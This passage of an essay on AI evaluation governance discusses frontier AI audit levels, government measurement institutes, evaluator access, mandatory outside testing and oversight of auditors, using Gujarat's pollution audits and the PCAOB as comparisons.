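Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular outside audits of the leading developers' safety and security. They sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much confidence the findings deserve. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for developers near the forefront. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It requires auditors to see more private information, examine the whole company and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

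The levels show how far an auditor depended on the developer, which would have been useful to know about OpenAI's self-reported FrontierMath score in December 2024. A leaderboard could use a simpler scale, with the lowest grade for scores that developers report themselves and a higher one for scores that the scorekeeper gets by testing the public version of the model on hidden questions.

A grade for thoroughness doesn't make the auditor independent. A developer that pays for a level 2 audit and can hire someone else next year still has influence over the result. To reduce that influence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from industry jobs, and they want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

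They have a stake in the proposal, though this doesn't make it wrong. Several work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and such organisations would get more work if audits became compulsory or customary.

The proposal handles outdated results well. Each finding would be published with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions changed, for instance after a major update to the model. Arena's rule that a tested model must match the released one has a similar purpose. Similarly, when the TPC revises a benchmark, results on the old version normally become "historical" after six months unless the company updates them.

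Deep audits would cost far more than running a benchmark, and the cost would rise with the audit level. Large developers could easily afford them, but small ones might not, so requiring the same level of every developer could protect the largest companies from competition. Brundage and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recommending level 2 only for the leading companies.

### Government institutes

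A government institute doesn't need developers as customers, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, have formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network issued *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators.

The guidance is mostly technical. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, to check whether the test can still separate the best models, and to compare automatic grading with human judgements on a sample. Its chapters cover selecting, running and debugging tests, but not who should pay the evaluator or hear complaints.

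It also covers only existing tests with automatic grading. Tests of AI agents are outside its scope, though it says many of its practices apply to them and points readers to other guides. It should help evaluators avoid worn-out question sets, but they will need other guidance for the long tasks that the newest models perform independently.

Publicly funded evaluators face political pressure, because a government may want its country's developers to look strong or may have bought the model under test. Public bodies' priorities can also change. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024, has since dropped "safety" from its name and refocused on the science of measurement. There is no sign that anybody altered a score, but the change shows how governments can redirect a public custodian. Joint tests by institutes in several countries would make it harder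 for one government to bias a result.

Institutes don't automatically get better access than private evaluators, either. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK's institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies often allow such tests voluntarily, so an institute may fear losing access just as a private evaluator does.

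The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues suggest defining through three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they see some of its internal workings and substantial information about it, and at the highest they can examine and retrain it. A definition like this would help any evaluator, because developers would have less room to give friendly evaluators better access than critical ones.

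### Making outside tests compulsory

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory outside testing of the leading developers. A legal requirement would remove one source of pressure on evaluators, because a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by ending all outside testing.

But a duty to undergo testing doesn't settle who picks the evaluator, pays it, holds the questions, publishes the results or hears appeals. Lawmakers could combine it with a shared fund, accredited auditors or a public institute. These choices matter a great deal, because Gujarat's audits were already compulsory when 29% of readings were false. The state could close a plant or cut off its electricity for failing to file a report, and about 28% of the plants in the trial still filed none in 2009. (Some had closed or said that the rule did not apply to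 them.)

Compulsory testing also gives companies and politicians more to gain from controlling the tests. Large developers know the technology best and will inevitably advise on the rules, and they could favour tests that suit their models or cost more than a small competitor can afford. Anthropic would be one of the companies tested, so it has an interest in how the rules are written as well as in whether testing is required. Politicians could use the tests to put pressure on developers, especially if a failed test could delay a model's release. A test written into law is also harder to replace when models become too capable for it. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring testing in the statute but leaving the choice of tests to a body that can revise them every few months.

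### Who would audit the custodian?

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the non-profit board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

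Congress created the US audit oversight board in 2002 and let it investigate complaints, impose fines and decide who may audit companies. But as Duflo and colleagues point out, the law still let companies hire their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. An oversight board can therefore make bad audits riskier without removing the conflict of interest that encourages them.

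Gujarat's repeat measurements were a more direct check because they tested whether the readings were right, not just whether the auditor had followed procedure. The choice of checkers also mattered, because the engineers came from colleges that were certified to audit a different class of plant and so never competed for the work they were checking. A university laboratory could do this checking in AI if it accepted no contracts from the developers or evaluators concerned.

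The checkers also need watching, because Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period they might begin to collude with the auditors, which a two-year trial could easily miss. Changing the checking laboratory every year or two would make collusion harder, as would publishing each repeat score beside the original. Sealed tests and a register of runs would help stop the custodian from quietly dropping inconvenient runs.
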